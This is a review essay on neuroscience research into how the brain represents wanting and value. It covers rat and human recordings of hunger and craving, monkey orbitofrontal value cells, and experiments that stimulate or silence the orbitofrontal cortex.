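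Cue-triggered wanting can change with the body's needs, even though it seems easier to explain without a stored value for the goal than other kinds of wanting. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth, and the rats learned to turn away from the lever. They then used drugs to give the rats a strong need for salt, which the rats had never felt before. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted the salt in their new state. A single stored value for the lever would still have been negative, so the rats must have retained something about what the lever predicted, which their new need could turn from repellent to attractive.

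### Recordings from people

Few studies have recorded reward signals inside the human brain. *Emerging insights in human brain and behavior from intracranial recordings* lists 15 studies of reward from 2009 to 2024, with an average of about 12 participants.

The most direct recordings of food craving come from three people. In *Brain activity associated with breakthrough food preoccupation in an individual on tirzepatide*, Choi, Nho and colleagues (2025) studied patients with severe obesity who lost control of their eating. The patients used a magnet to trigger recordings from electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, either when they were intensely preoccupied with food or when they were relaxing. In two patients, slow rhythms of up to 7 cycles a second were stronger during the preoccupation than during relaxation. The implant then stimulated the area whenever it detected this signal, and after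 some months the difference was gone and the patients had fewer episodes.

The third patient was taking tirzepatide, a drug for diabetes and obesity. In months two to four after surgery, the patient reported five episodes, and the rhythm during them was no stronger than at rest. In months five to seven, the stronger rhythm appeared and the patient reported 11 episodes, despite taking the maximum dose. Choi and colleagues call this a single uncontrolled case and cannot rule out recovery from surgery or the passage of time as the cause of the change. The rhythm doesn't seem to measure hunger, since Penn Medicine, where the team works, says it precedes the urge to binge but not ordinary hunger before a meal. It could still reflect distress about food as much as desire for it.

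In people, ordinary hunger can strengthen one part of the brain's response to food and weaken another. In *Separating Subjective from Objective Food Value in the Human Insula*, Hébert-Seropian, Boucher and colleagues (2025) recorded from the insula, which receives taste and bodily signals, in eight epilepsy patients. The patients looked at pictures of food after a ten-hour fast and again after breakfast. Hunger increased the response 350 to 450 milliseconds after a picture appeared, but the earlier response, at 150 to 250 milliseconds, was larger after breakfast, which the team had not predicted. The hungry session always came first, so familiarity with the task may explain some of the difference.

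### Deficit, goal or neither

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026) that a small set of wants has lasting control over a much larger cognitive system. The thirst experiments support a similar claim, since activating one small group of cells changed activity in most of the regions recorded. But cells can trigger drinking without representing it.

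The thirst sensors plausibly represent a deficit, because their firing follows the concentration of the blood. Hunger cells fit this description less well, because they fall quiet as soon as a mouse sees food. The mouse is then still as short of energy as before and is about to eat eagerly, so their firing matches neither its deficit nor how much it wants the food.

A need is also different from a goal. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) gave 15 mice that were both hungry and thirsty a free choice between food and water on each trial. The mice took one reward many times in a row and then abruptly switched. Their last choice predicted the next one better than the size of either need did. When the needs were about equal, the mice repeated their choice more than 90 percent of the time.

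In the second before the odor, about 20 percent of the recorded neurons, spread across many regions, carried information about the coming choice. Most of these neurons also carried other information. Richman and colleagues describe this activity as a distributed goal-like state. Artificial thirst could switch a hungry mouse from food to water, though not every time, and the mouse kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off. Thirst therefore makes water more likely to be the goal but doesn't fully determine whether it is the goal at a given moment.

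## Do neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode how much an option is wanted?

The best evidence that they do comes from monkeys choosing between juices. In an experiment published in 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad offered two macaques a choice of two juices, in amounts that varied from trial to trial, and recorded the activity of 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex. Symbols on a screen showed the two offers, for instance one drop of one juice on the left and three drops of the other on the right. The monkey moved its eyes to the offer it wanted and received that juice.

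### Putting a number on a preference

Call the juice that the monkey prefers A and the other one B. If the amounts are equal, the monkey nearly always takes A, but it will give up a drop of A for enough B. If *qA* and *qB* are the amounts on offer, the chance that the monkey takes B is

*P*(B) = Φ(*a*₀ + *a*₁ log(*qB*/*qA*))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and 0 into one half. The experimenters fit *a*₀ and *a*₁ to the monkey's choices.

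Suppose the best fit for one session is *a*₀ = −2.2 and *a*₁ = 2. The monkey is equally likely to take either juice when the expression in brackets is zero, which happens when log(*qB*/*qA*) is 2.2/2, or 1.1. There must then be exp(1.1), or about 3, times as much B as A. This ratio is the relative value of the two juices:

*ρ* = exp(−*a*₀/*a*₁)

One drop of A is therefore worth about three drops of B to this monkey. The same curve predicts that the monkey will choose two drops of B over one of A on about 21 percent of trials, and four drops of B over one of A on about 72 percent. A larger *a*₁ would make its choices more consistent. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) describes a real session in which *ρ* was 4.1. That monkey usually, but not always, chose six drops of B over one of A, and it sometimes chose three drops of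 B over one of A.

An animal that followed a policy without storing values could also have a *ρ*, so the recordings were needed to find out whether anything in the brain varies with value on this scale.

### Three groups of cells

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe three groups of neurons found in the experiment. The firing of offer value cells varies with the value of one of the two juices on offer. The firing of chosen value cells varies with the value of whichever juice the monkey takes. The firing of chosen juice cells depends on which juice it takes, regardless of the amount. These three variables explained the neurons' activity better than many others the researchers tested, including the total value of the two offers and the difference between them.

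If *ρ* is 3 and we measure value in drops of B, the cells should follow these quantities:

| Cell | 1A or 2B, monkey takes A | 1A or 2B, monkey takes B | 1A or 4B, monkey takes B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer value of A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Offer value of B | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Chosen value | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Chosen juice, tuned to A | High | Low | Low |

Most such value cells fire faster as the value rises, but some fire more slowly. Either way, a chosen value cell should respond equally to one drop of A and three drops of B, although the rewards differ in volume and taste. *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons*, on Wolfram Schultz's website, reports a similar result for options that each combine two juices. When monkeys were indifferent between two such bundles, their OFC neurons responded similarly to both, even though the amounts of juice differed.

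Offer value cells are the best candidates for encoding how much the monkey wants a juice, because they respond to the juice even if the monkey then rejects it. The activity of the other two groups depends on what the monkey chooses, so it may reflect the monkey's intention or its expectation of the juice.

An offer value cell for A also nearly passes the separability test, since its firing doesn't change when the experimenter adds more B. The population does well on readability too. *Studying neural responses for multi-component economic choices in human and non-human primates* reports that linear decoders predicted monkeys' choices with 80 percent accuracy from as few as ten OFC neurons. But predicting a choice is easier than recovering each option's value, and a decoder could do it using only cells that reflect the outcome of the decision.

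### Movement, taste and other explanations

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad checked that the signals did not reflect the position of the juice symbols or the coming eye movement. Offer value cells for apple juice responded the same way whether its symbol was on the left or the right, and chosen value cells responded the same way whichever direction the monkey had to look.

Other experiments have found signals related to position in the OFC. In one, neurons fired differently at the end of a trial depending on whether the monkey had chosen the left or right target. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai suggest that these neurons encoded the identity of the chosen target, because the targets differed only in their location. That may be right, but no recording from a task like this could show whether the neurons encoded identity or location. The findings in rats differ more from those in the monkey juice experiment.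 According to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, the responses of rat OFC neurons depended mostly on how much reward was available on each side and which side the rat chose.

If the signal in monkeys is value, it should also combine whatever makes an offer better or worse. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review several experiments that support this. Some OFC neurons responded in opposite directions to more juice and to a longer wait for it. Others combined the amount of juice with the effort needed to get it. In another experiment, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters. OFC activity followed the combined value of the juice and the picture, as measured by how much juice the monkeys would give up, so it could not be a taste signal. There is also evidence against a combined value signal. *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent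 comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values* (Perkins and Rich, 2025) reports neurons that encoded the attribute a monkey was attending to, independently of the option's other attributes.

### Changing the menu

If a diner prefers lobster to steak and steak to salmon, we expect her to prefer lobster to salmon as well. This property of preferences is called transitivity. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) uses this example to explain a second study by Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, which appeared in print in 2008. They found that neurons encoding the value of one juice responded to it in the same way no matter which other juice the monkey could choose instead, a property called menu invariance.

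Menu invariance would explain why choices are usually transitive. If each option has a fixed value and the diner always takes the option with the higher value, then a diner who picks lobster over steak and steak over salmon will also pick lobster over salmon. She could pick salmon over lobster only if an option's value changed with the alternative. People sometimes make such circular choices when experimenters design the options carefully, so menu invariance presumably has limits, or something besides these values affects the choice.

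What the neurons encode is less stable when all the options change. Xie and Padoa-Schioppa, in *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions*, recorded from 718 neurons while monkeys chose between one pair of juices and then between two new ones. Offer value cells generally still encoded offer value, but for one of the new juices. For example, one cell that had encoded the value of kiwi punch later encoded the value of apple juice. Cells that encoded the value of the preferred juice in the first pair usually did the same for the preferred juice in the second.

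The cells may have switched only because their original juices were no longer offered. To test this, the researchers recorded 329 neurons while keeping one juice, A, and pairing it first with a worse juice and then with a better one. Cells that had encoded the value of A when it was the favorite typically switched to the new favorite, and cells that had encoded the value of the worse juice switched to A. Because A tasted the same throughout, taste can't explain the switch.

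The finding makes the value code look less like a code for taste, but it also means that no cell permanently represents the value of a particular juice. The cells that tracked the value of orange juice for Amelia at breakfast might track the value of wine at dinner. Menu invariance and remapping are compatible if neurons keep tracking the same options while those options recur, and switch to new ones when the set of options changes. The code would then be general within a setting, but a readout fitted in one setting could detect the same kind of value in another and assign it to the wrong drink.

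### Changing the scale

Values also differ enormously in size. Amelia may choose between two drinks in the morning and two cars in the afternoon, but her neurons can fire only so fast. OFC neurons deal with smaller versions of this problem by range adaptation, which means that they use about the same range of firing rates for whatever range of values is currently available. Padoa-Schioppa (2010) summarizes the relation as

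*f* = *c*₀ + Δ × *V*/Δ*V*

where *f* is the firing rate, *c*₀ the rate for an offer worth nothing, Δ the range of firing rates, *V* the offer's value and Δ*V* the range of values on offer. Suppose *c*₀ is 5 spikes a second and Δ is 20. If values run from 0 to 4, an offer worth 2 produces 15 spikes a second. If they run from 0 to 10, the same offer produces only 9, and an offer worth 5 produces 15. Padoa-Schioppa found this pattern across 937 offer value responses and 817 chosen value responses, each response being the activity of one cell in one part of the trial. Another study found that full adaptation took at least 10 to 20 trials.

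Range adaptation would cause a problem if the brain simply compared the firing rates for the two juices. Suppose a monkey has been choosing between up to two drops of juice A and up to five of juice B. One drop of A is half of A's maximum, so it would produce the same firing rate as two and a half drops of B. If the experimenter raised the maximum of B to ten drops, one drop of A would match five drops of B, and the monkey's relative value for A would appear to double.

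Rustichini and colleagues tested this by halving or doubling the range of one juice partway through 220 sessions. The relative value of the juices barely changed, with the ratio between the two halves of a session averaging 1.006. Something further along the circuit must therefore correct for the adaptation, perhaps by changing the strength of the connections from offer value cells. The adaptation still helps, because a steeper response makes nearby values easier to tell apart. Rustichini and colleagues proved that, for neurons with linear responses, the adaptation gives the animal the highest expected payoff.

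The results on the test of generality are mixed. The same firing rate in the OFC can correspond to different amounts of wanting, depending on what other options have been available recently. But the relation between firing and value stays close to linear in each setting, so only the conversion factor needs to change, which is a much milder failure than needing a new code each time.

### Drinking until the juice loses its appeal

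Some OFC neurons stop responding to a food once a monkey has eaten its fill, as a value signal should. Rolls found that the loss is specific to that food, since a neuron that no longer responded to glucose still responded to blackcurrant juice. Neurons in the primary taste cortex, which sends taste signals to the OFC, kept responding to the glucose. However, the OFC neurons were responding to food already in the mouth, so their activity may be closer to enjoyment than to desire. Value signals may also arise before the OFC, since *Neuronal activity in the gustatory cortex during economic choice* (2024) reports that neurons in the taste area of the insula represent the value of the juice a monkey chooses, as well as its flavor and quantity.

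Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, measured the loss of value more precisely. A monkey that is sick of grape juice may refuse it whenever it can have something else, which leaves no point of indifference from which to calculate the juice's value. The researchers therefore offered two monkeys bundles of two juices. Early in one session, a monkey was indifferent between 0.6 milliliters of blackcurrant juice alone and 0.1 milliliters of blackcurrant with 0.3 of grape, so the 0.3 milliliters of grape juice was worth 0.5 milliliters of blackcurrant. As the monkey drank, it needed more and more blackcurrant in the mixed bundle to remain indifferent, which meant that the same amount of grape juice was worth less.

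Of 424 orbitofrontal neurons tested, 98 encoded chosen value, and 82 of those changed their responses as the monkeys became sated. One cell's peak response to the largest amount of grape juice fell by 75 percent, from 15.2 to 3.8 spikes a second, but its peak response to blackcurrant fell by only 29 percent. When the alternative was an empty bundle, 55 of the cells tested fired faster for better bundles. During satiety, 31 of these responded more weakly, as expected, but 21 responded more strongly, which is hard to reconcile with a simple value signal. The experiment couldn't test offer value cells, which matter most for desire, because the monkeys could not recognize the bundles as distinct objects.

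### Three risky options

Until recently, most of this evidence came from choices between two offers. *Economic Decisions through Circuit Inhibition* (Ballesta and Padoa-Schioppa, 2019) showed that similar groups of cells take part in the choice whether the offers appear together or one after the other. *Neuronal Activity in Orbitofrontal Cortex during Trinary Choices under Risk* (Barretto-Garcia, Tu and Padoa-Schioppa, 2026) reported recordings from macaques choosing among three juices that differed in flavor, amount and probability of delivery.

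Risk makes it easier to separate subjective value from expected value. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* models the value of a risky offer as *ρqp*^*γ*, where *q* is the amount, *p* the probability and *γ* the animal's attitude to risk. If *γ* is 1, an even chance of two drops is worth as much as one certain drop of the same juice. If *γ* is 0.5, the gamble is worth 2 × √0.5, or about 1.4 drops, so the animal seeks risk.

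The monkeys in the 2026 study were generally risk seeking, and the activity of the offer value cells reflected this. When the monkeys' attitude to risk changed between sessions, the cells' activity changed with it. A neuron that responded only to the amount and probability on the screen would not have done this, so the result is some of the best evidence that the signal is subjective. The study again found cells that encoded individual offers, the monkey's choice and the value of the chosen option. The code stayed the same when the number of options changed, and adding an option did not alter the monkeys' preference between the others. However, some OFC cells encoded the side of the screen the monkey chose.

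These results are all correlations, but *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak electrical stimulation of the OFC disrupted monkeys' comparison of juices.

### The same scale for food and money

People can want things that have almost nothing in common, such as a snack, a sum of money or a shorter wait. The brain could compare them by putting their values on a single scale, called a common currency. *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes subjective value as generally understood in this way in neuroeconomics, the study of the brain during economic decisions.

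Human imaging gives some support to the idea. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai list experiments in which people in scanners weighed money against food, risk or delay, or the probability of electric shocks against their number. In one, people made imaginary choices between saving more lives and having a better chance of a successful rescue. All these experiments found activity related to subjective value in the medial or central OFC. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* describes a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, in which several regions followed the value of rewards overall, but only the vmPFC did so for each type of reward separately. However, *Neural Correlates of Emotion Regulation in the Ventral Prefrontal Cortex* notes that some studies have not found the signal in situations where people may have been computing value.

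Overlapping activity does not establish a common currency. Because fMRI pools so many neurons, the scanner would show the same active spot for food and money even if separate, intermingled cells in the vmPFC responded to each. Researchers would also have to show that the same pattern of activity corresponds to the same worth for both goods. Averaging can also hide a value signal, because cells that fire faster for better options may cancel out cells that fire more slowly for them.

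Human studies also often find the signal nearer the midline than the monkey recordings, which found the three groups of cells in the central OFC. This may be partly because scanners pick up a weak or distorted signal from the central OFC. Some of the medial activity may also reflect bodily reactions, such as a change in heart rate. Still, both areas carry value signals. *Irrational choices via a curvilinear representational geometry for value* reports that the firing of 46 of 122 neurons in monkey vmPFC was related to an offer's value. In people, *A Neural Mechanism in the Human Orbitofrontal Cortex for Preferring High-Fat Foods* reports that fine-grained patterns of activity in the middle and lateral OFC predicted how much participants would pay for food they were tasting.

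### Electrodes in the human brain

Recordings from inside the skull avoid the distortion and follow rapid changes, though each electrode contact still picks up many neurons. Lopez-Persem, Bastin and colleagues (2020), in *Four core properties of the human brain valuation system*, recorded from 36 people with epilepsy as they rated how much they liked different items. Fast activity in both the vmPFC and the lateral OFC rose with the ratings. This happened for different kinds of items and even during a task that didn't ask about preferences, so the signal does not depend on making a choice. But activity before an item appeared also predicted its rating. That activity could not have represented the value of an item the person hadn't seen yet, and may have reflected a mood that influenced the rating.

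In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, Shih, Yu and colleagues (2023) used an auction to measure how much 20 epilepsy patients valued snacks. The patients saw one snack at a time and stated the most they would pay for it, up to 200 New Taiwan dollars. In this type of auction, the computer then draws a random price, and the patient buys the snack at that price if it is no higher than the bid. Bidding too little risks missing a snack worth having and bidding too much risks overpaying, so the best strategy is to bid what the snack is worth to the patient.

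Significant value signals appeared at 29 percent of the 166 contacts analyzed in the OFC. About half of these contacts followed only the value of the current snack, almost a third followed only the value of the previous one, and the rest followed both. Some contacts in the hippocampus and insula carried similar signals.

OFC activity was higher when the current snack was worth more and lower when the previous snack had been worth more. Animals show a similar adjustment to recent rewards, which *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards* found in about 15 percent of neurons in the rat's lateral OFC. But the patients tended to bid more after a high bid, which is the opposite of the shift in OFC activity. The average activity therefore can't directly represent what the patients would pay, unless other neurons correct for the previous snack, as they appear to correct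 for range adaptation in monkeys.

The patients saw only one snack at a time, so the experiment also could not show whether the human OFC has separate signals for two things a person wants at once, as the monkey OFC seems to have for two juices. To find out, researchers would need to record single neurons while people choose between options.

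## Does disturbing the orbitofrontal cortex change what is chosen?

Disturbing the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) changes what monkeys choose, and in one experiment the choices shifted in the direction that the value code predicts. In *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) passed small electric currents through the OFC of three macaques as they chose between juices. The currents could not target the cells for only one juice, because the cells for the two juices lie side by side. Researchers have done more selective stimulation in the visual area MT, where cells that prefer the same direction of motion sit together in columns. Since a current in the OFC excites both groups of cells, the team needed situations in which exciting both would still have a predictable effect.

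### Two experiments with electric current

In the first experiment, two monkeys saw the offers one after the other, each for half a second. On about half the trials, the researchers applied a current of at least 100 microamperes (millionths of an ampere) during one of the offers. In 29 sessions they stimulated during the first offer, and the monkeys chose the second more often than on trials without the current. In 25 other sessions they stimulated during the second offer, and choices shifted toward the first. The shift was weaker at 50 microamperes and absent at 25.

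Ballesta and colleagues suggest two reasons why exciting value cells made the offer on the screen less attractive. Cells already responding to the visible juice can't increase their firing as much, so the current adds more to the value of the juice that isn't on the screen. Strong currents can also send impulses backward along nerve fibers, where they collide with the natural impulses and cancel them, so the cells' output no longer reflects the offer. Either way, the experiment shows that disturbing the OFC changes what the monkey chooses, though a current that merely distracted the monkey from the offer on the screen might have had the same effect.

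The second experiment made a more specific prediction. Two monkeys saw both offers at once while the researchers applied 50 microamperes, which makes nearby cells fire somewhat faster without overwhelming them. Because the circuit that reads OFC neurons has to correct for their range adaptation, an extra spike should count for more value when the range of values is wide:

δ*V* = (δ*r*/Δ*r*) × Δ*V*

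Here δ*r* is the extra firing, Δ*r* the cells' full range of firing rates, Δ*V* the range of values for that juice, and δ*V* the value that the current adds. Suppose the cells' range is 20 spikes a second and the current adds one spike a second, or a twentieth of the range. If offers of juice A run from 0 to 4 in value and offers of juice B from 0 to 10, the current adds 0.2 to the value of A and 0.5 to the value of B, so the monkey should choose B more often. If one drop of A was worth three drops of B without the current, it should be worth 3 + 0.2 − 0.5, or 2.7, with it. If the ranges were reversed, the same current should favor A.

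Over 97 sessions, choices tended to shift toward the juice with the wider range in both monkeys. The correlation between the difference in ranges and the size of the shift was only about 0.34, so much of the variation between sessions had other causes. But the shift also generally followed the ranges in 33 pairs of consecutive sessions in which the researchers kept the juices and electrode position the same and changed only the amounts on offer. The effect was at least as strong in 31 sessions in which the monkeys had chosen the two juices about equally often, which makes it less likely that the current confused them and they fell back on whichever juice they usually chose.

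This is better evidence than disruption because a distracted or confused monkey would have no reason to favor the juice with the wider range. The researchers derived the direction of the shift from what the cells encode, as the test of use requires. The result also points to the offer value cells. Chosen juice cells do not adapt to the range of values, and chosen value cells adapt to a single range for both juices, so exciting either group should not produce this bias. But the experiment raised the values of both juices, one more than the other, and nobody has yet raised the value of one juice in a monkey's OFC without changing the other's.

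The same laboratory then tested whether stimulation affects the comparison of values in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*. Two monkeys again saw the offers in sequence, but the current was only 5 to 15 microamperes. Stimulation during the second offer, in 42 sessions, made choices more variable without changing the relative value of the juices or the balance between first and second offers. Stimulation during the first offer, in 49 sessions, did not make choices more variable. Because the monkeys could compare the offers only once the second had appeared, the researchers concluded that the current had disrupted the comparison and left the values themselves intact. Recordings in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019) provide some support,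 since many OFC neurons encoded the difference in value between two options when the second one appeared.

Puzzlingly, stimulation made choices more variable at 5 to 15 microamperes and again at about 125, but not at 25 or 50. The researchers suggest that the weakest currents mainly excite inhibitory cells and so upset the balance the comparison depends on, but they have not tested this. They also say other areas may take part in the comparison.

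### Switching the area off in mice and rats

Stimulation can show that OFC activity influences choices, but researchers have to remove that activity to test whether choices depend on it. Most experiments that do this during choices between goods have used rodents.

Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, trained mice to choose between water and sugar water. An odor identified each drink, the odor's concentration indicated the amount, and the mouse chose by licking the left or right spout. In seven mice, the researchers used light to excite inhibitory neurons in the lateral orbital area, the likely counterpart of the monkey's central OFC, which silenced the cells around them. Every mouse's choices became more variable, and the relative value of the drinks rose or fell unpredictably from session to session. Most of the mice relied more on simple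 patterns, such as licking the same side or repeating the last choice. The light had no such effect in three mice without the light-sensitive protein.

Because the offers were smells, the mice might have had trouble smelling them. But the impairment was worse in mice in which the light-sensitive protein had reached more of the lateral orbital area, and it showed no such relation to the amount in the olfactory bulb. That comparison included only five mice, and Kuwabara and colleagues do not rule out some contribution from olfactory areas.

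Experiments in rats gave the opposite result. In *Lateral orbitofrontal inactivation dissociates devaluation-sensitive behavior and economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2017) silenced the lateral OFC. This did not affect rats' choices between foods, although it disrupted behavior that depended on a food's current value. Human imaging more often finds value signals near the midline, so they may have silenced the wrong part. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) therefore repeated the experiment on the medial OFC of six rats.

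These rats chose between flavored pellets by touching one of two screens. The shape of the symbol on each screen indicated the flavor, and its number of segments indicated how many pellets the rat would get. On average, a pellet of the preferred flavor was worth about 1.65 of the other, whether or not the medial OFC was silenced, and the experiment could have detected a change of about a tenth. The rats were also as consistent with the medial OFC silenced as without. If one bacon pellet is worth two banana pellets and one banana pellet is worth 1.5 grain pellets, a bacon pellet should be worth three grain pellets. The rats' preferences came about as close to this rule in both conditions.

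Silencing the medial OFC did have an effect when four of the rats had to press a lever for pellets, and each pellet required more presses than the last. They gave up sooner with the light on, but ate just as many free pellets from a bowl. The medial OFC therefore seems to affect how hard a rat will work for food, though rats can still tell which food they prefer when it is silenced.

### Why the results disagree

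Kuwabara and colleagues suspect that the 2017 experiment did not silence the rats' OFC thoroughly enough. The rats had received the gene for the light-sensitive protein through a virus, which takes time to work, and the team tested the rats' choices before their response to a change in a food's value. The method also tends to silence neurons less completely than the one used in the mice.

Later experiments make this explanation less likely. In *Processing in Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required to Estimate Subjective Preference*, Gardner, Sanchez and colleagues (2020) gave well-trained rats two kinds of new choice. One kind offered familiar pairs of pellets in new amounts, such as three of one against eight of the other. Even with the lateral OFC silenced, the rats immediately chose as their existing preferences predicted, so they could not have been relying on a memorized response to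 each display.

Other choices involved two familiar pellets that the rats had never had to choose between. Even untreated rats took about 44 trials to settle on a stable preference. With the lateral OFC silenced, the rats' early choices were more erratic and further from their eventual preference, and they still hadn't fully caught up by the end of the session. Silencing the medial OFC had no significant effect. After the rats had two more days of experience with the same pairs, silencing the lateral OFC no longer made a difference. This suggests that the virus didn't just need more time to work, since the effect should then have grown between the two tests.

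A familiar choice can come to depend on the OFC again if the value of a food changes. In *Real-Time Value Integration during Economic Choice Is Regulated by Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2019), 13 rats ate one kind of pellet before choosing between it and another. Eating the less preferred pellet usually made them want it less, whereas eating the preferred one tended to make them want it more. Preferences shifted in the expected direction in 19 of 24 control sessions but in only 10 of 23 sessions with the lateral OFC silenced. The shifts were about as large with the OFC silenced, but they no longer depended on which food the rats had eaten.

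In rats, then, the lateral OFC matters when the animal has to work out anew what an option is worth. This does not easily explain the results in mice, which had practiced choosing between the same two drinks for at least five days before testing. Gardner and colleagues point out that the mice knew only one pair of drinks, whereas their rats had experience with many pairs of foods. The use of smells, or more complete silencing, could also explain the difference. Testing mice on several pairs of foods with visual symbols would help separate these explanations. Cells in the mice also differed from the monkeys' offer value cells, in that they mostly encoded the value of whatever was on one side.

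The monkeys were also highly trained, so practice cannot explain why they were affected. But stimulation adds a false signal, which is a different test from removing a true one. OFC value signals could influence practiced choices even if other circuits would manage those choices without them. The stimulation experiments are good evidence that monkeys use these signals, but they do not show that the monkeys need them.

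Another possibility is that values in the rat OFC mainly serve learning. In *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022) separated learning from choice with a two-step task. A rat first chose one of two ports. One choice made the left water port available 80 percent of the time and the right one 20 percent of the time, and the other choice did the reverse. The rat then had to go to the available port, which gave water with a probability of either 80 or 20 percent. These probabilities switched from time to time, so the rat had to keep learning about the water ports, but it never chose between them directly.

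Suppose the rat expects water 70 percent of the time on the left and 30 percent on the right. The first choice that leads left 80 percent of the time is worth 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.62, and the other is worth 0.38. The values the rat learns (0.7 and 0.3) therefore differ from the values it chooses by (0.62 and 0.38). In recordings of 477 single cells and small groups of cells from six rats, OFC activity followed the value of the water port the rat had reached and only weakly reflected the values of the first choices. Silencing the OFC in nine rats changed their behavior. A computer model reproduced this change when the values it learned from were disrupted, but not when the values it chose by were disrupted. In this task, the OFC seems to supply the prediction in the prediction error, while learning happens elsewhere.

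The rats worked only for water, so the experiment cannot show how they would weigh one good against another. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (Barack, 2025) quotes Padoa-Schioppa's argument that the monkeys in his experiments are no longer learning, so ideas from learning theory do not apply to them. That may be too strong, because the monkeys still tend to choose the same juice as on the previous trial. But a signal used only for learning would not explain why applying current during the offer changed the monkeys' choice on that trial.

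### What survives damage

According to Barack, monkeys with OFC lesions are as good as healthy monkeys at learning which objects go with food, and they remember what they learned before the damage. They have difficulty when the value of the food changes. After eating its fill of its favorite food, a healthy monkey starts choosing objects that go with another food, but a monkey with damage to the central OFC tends to keep choosing the objects that go with its favorite.

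Temporarily inactivating parts of the OFC shows when the monkey needs each one. Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection*, silenced either the back or the front of the central OFC, before or after the monkeys ate their fill. Silencing the back part impaired the shift in choice only when it was done before the meal, and silencing the front part impaired it only when done after. They also describe earlier work which found that the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, has to be active while the monkey eats but not when it later chooses. So the back part of the OFC helps update the food's value, but some other part of the brain must hold the new value, since the monkey can act on it with the back part silenced.

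Some problems after OFC damage may have little to do with the value cells. In *Separable Learning Systems in the Macaque Brain* (2010), Walton, Behrens and colleagues gave macaques three options whose payoffs kept changing. Animals with OFC lesions had trouble finding the best option after a change because they no longer linked each reward to the particular choice that had produced it. They could still choose based on a rough history of recent choices and rewards. The review *Medial and orbital frontal cortex in decision making and flexible behavior* attributes this problem to damage in an area on the outer border of the OFC, whereas the juice experiments recorded value cells in the central part.

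In people, damage to the vmPFC makes preferences less consistent. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah, whose work Barack cites, had patients choose between pairs of foods, famous people or colors. Those with vmPFC damage contradicted themselves more often than healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe, for instance by violating transitivity (choosing A over B and B over C, but C over A). When Nathalie Camille and her colleagues had patients choose between bundles of goods, those with vmPFC damage more often made sets of choices that no consistent ranking of the bundles could explain. Still, their choices were far from random. This looks more like a noisier comparison of values than a loss of preferences, though the lesions were large enough that they might have impaired several functions at once.

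Justin Reber and his colleagues found that patients with vmPFC damage, like the monkeys, have trouble after devaluation. The patients learned which choices led to which foods, but after eating one of the foods until they were full, they were less likely than other people to change their choices. Their damage is usually nearer the midline than the monkeys' damage.

*Distinct contributions of anterior and posterior orbitofrontal cortex to outcome-guided behavior* (Liu, Porter and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence from healthy people. Magnetic stimulation doesn't reach the OFC directly, so the researchers stimulated a spot on the side of the frontal lobe whose activity was closely linked to either the front or the back of each participant's lateral OFC. The 48 participants learned which abstract images predicted a sweet or a savory food smell. The next day they ate a meal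 that matched one of the smells and then chose between the images without receiving any smells.

After stimulation aimed at the back of the OFC just before the meal, people chose the images for the smell they had just had enough of more often than after sham stimulation. Stimulation aimed at the front had this effect only when given before learning, on the previous day. The first result is firmer, because the effect of stimulating before learning faded over repeated sessions and did not differ significantly between the front and back groups. But the effect of stimulating before the meal probably lasted into the choice test, so, unlike the injections in monkeys, this stimulation cannot separate updating a value from using it.

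People rated the smell of the food they had eaten as less pleasant whichever stimulation they received. But disturbing the orbitofrontal cortex made them worse at using this change to choose between images that predicted the food. If Amelia had a similar impairment, she might drink three glasses of juice, find its smell unappealing, and still pick the carton with the orange on it.

The preferences that survive must be realized outside the damaged or silenced tissue. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* lists several candidates: the medial prefrontal cortex, part of the dorsal striatum and part of the thalamus. All three carry signals related to subjective value, and interfering with any of them can change choices. Gardner and colleagues likewise argue that several circuits support such choices in parallel, each drawing on different information about the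 options. On that view, a rat's settled preference for bacon pellets over banana ones doesn't depend on any single part of the OFC, but the rat may need its lateral OFC to tell how much it wants bacon after a large meal of it.

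## Could the brain choose without computing values?

Hayden and Niv argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021) that the brain can choose without computing values, and probably does so most of the time. They accept that the firing of many neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) rises or falls with how good an option is, but they doubt that this activity is a value in the economist's sense, or that choices ordinarily depend on one.

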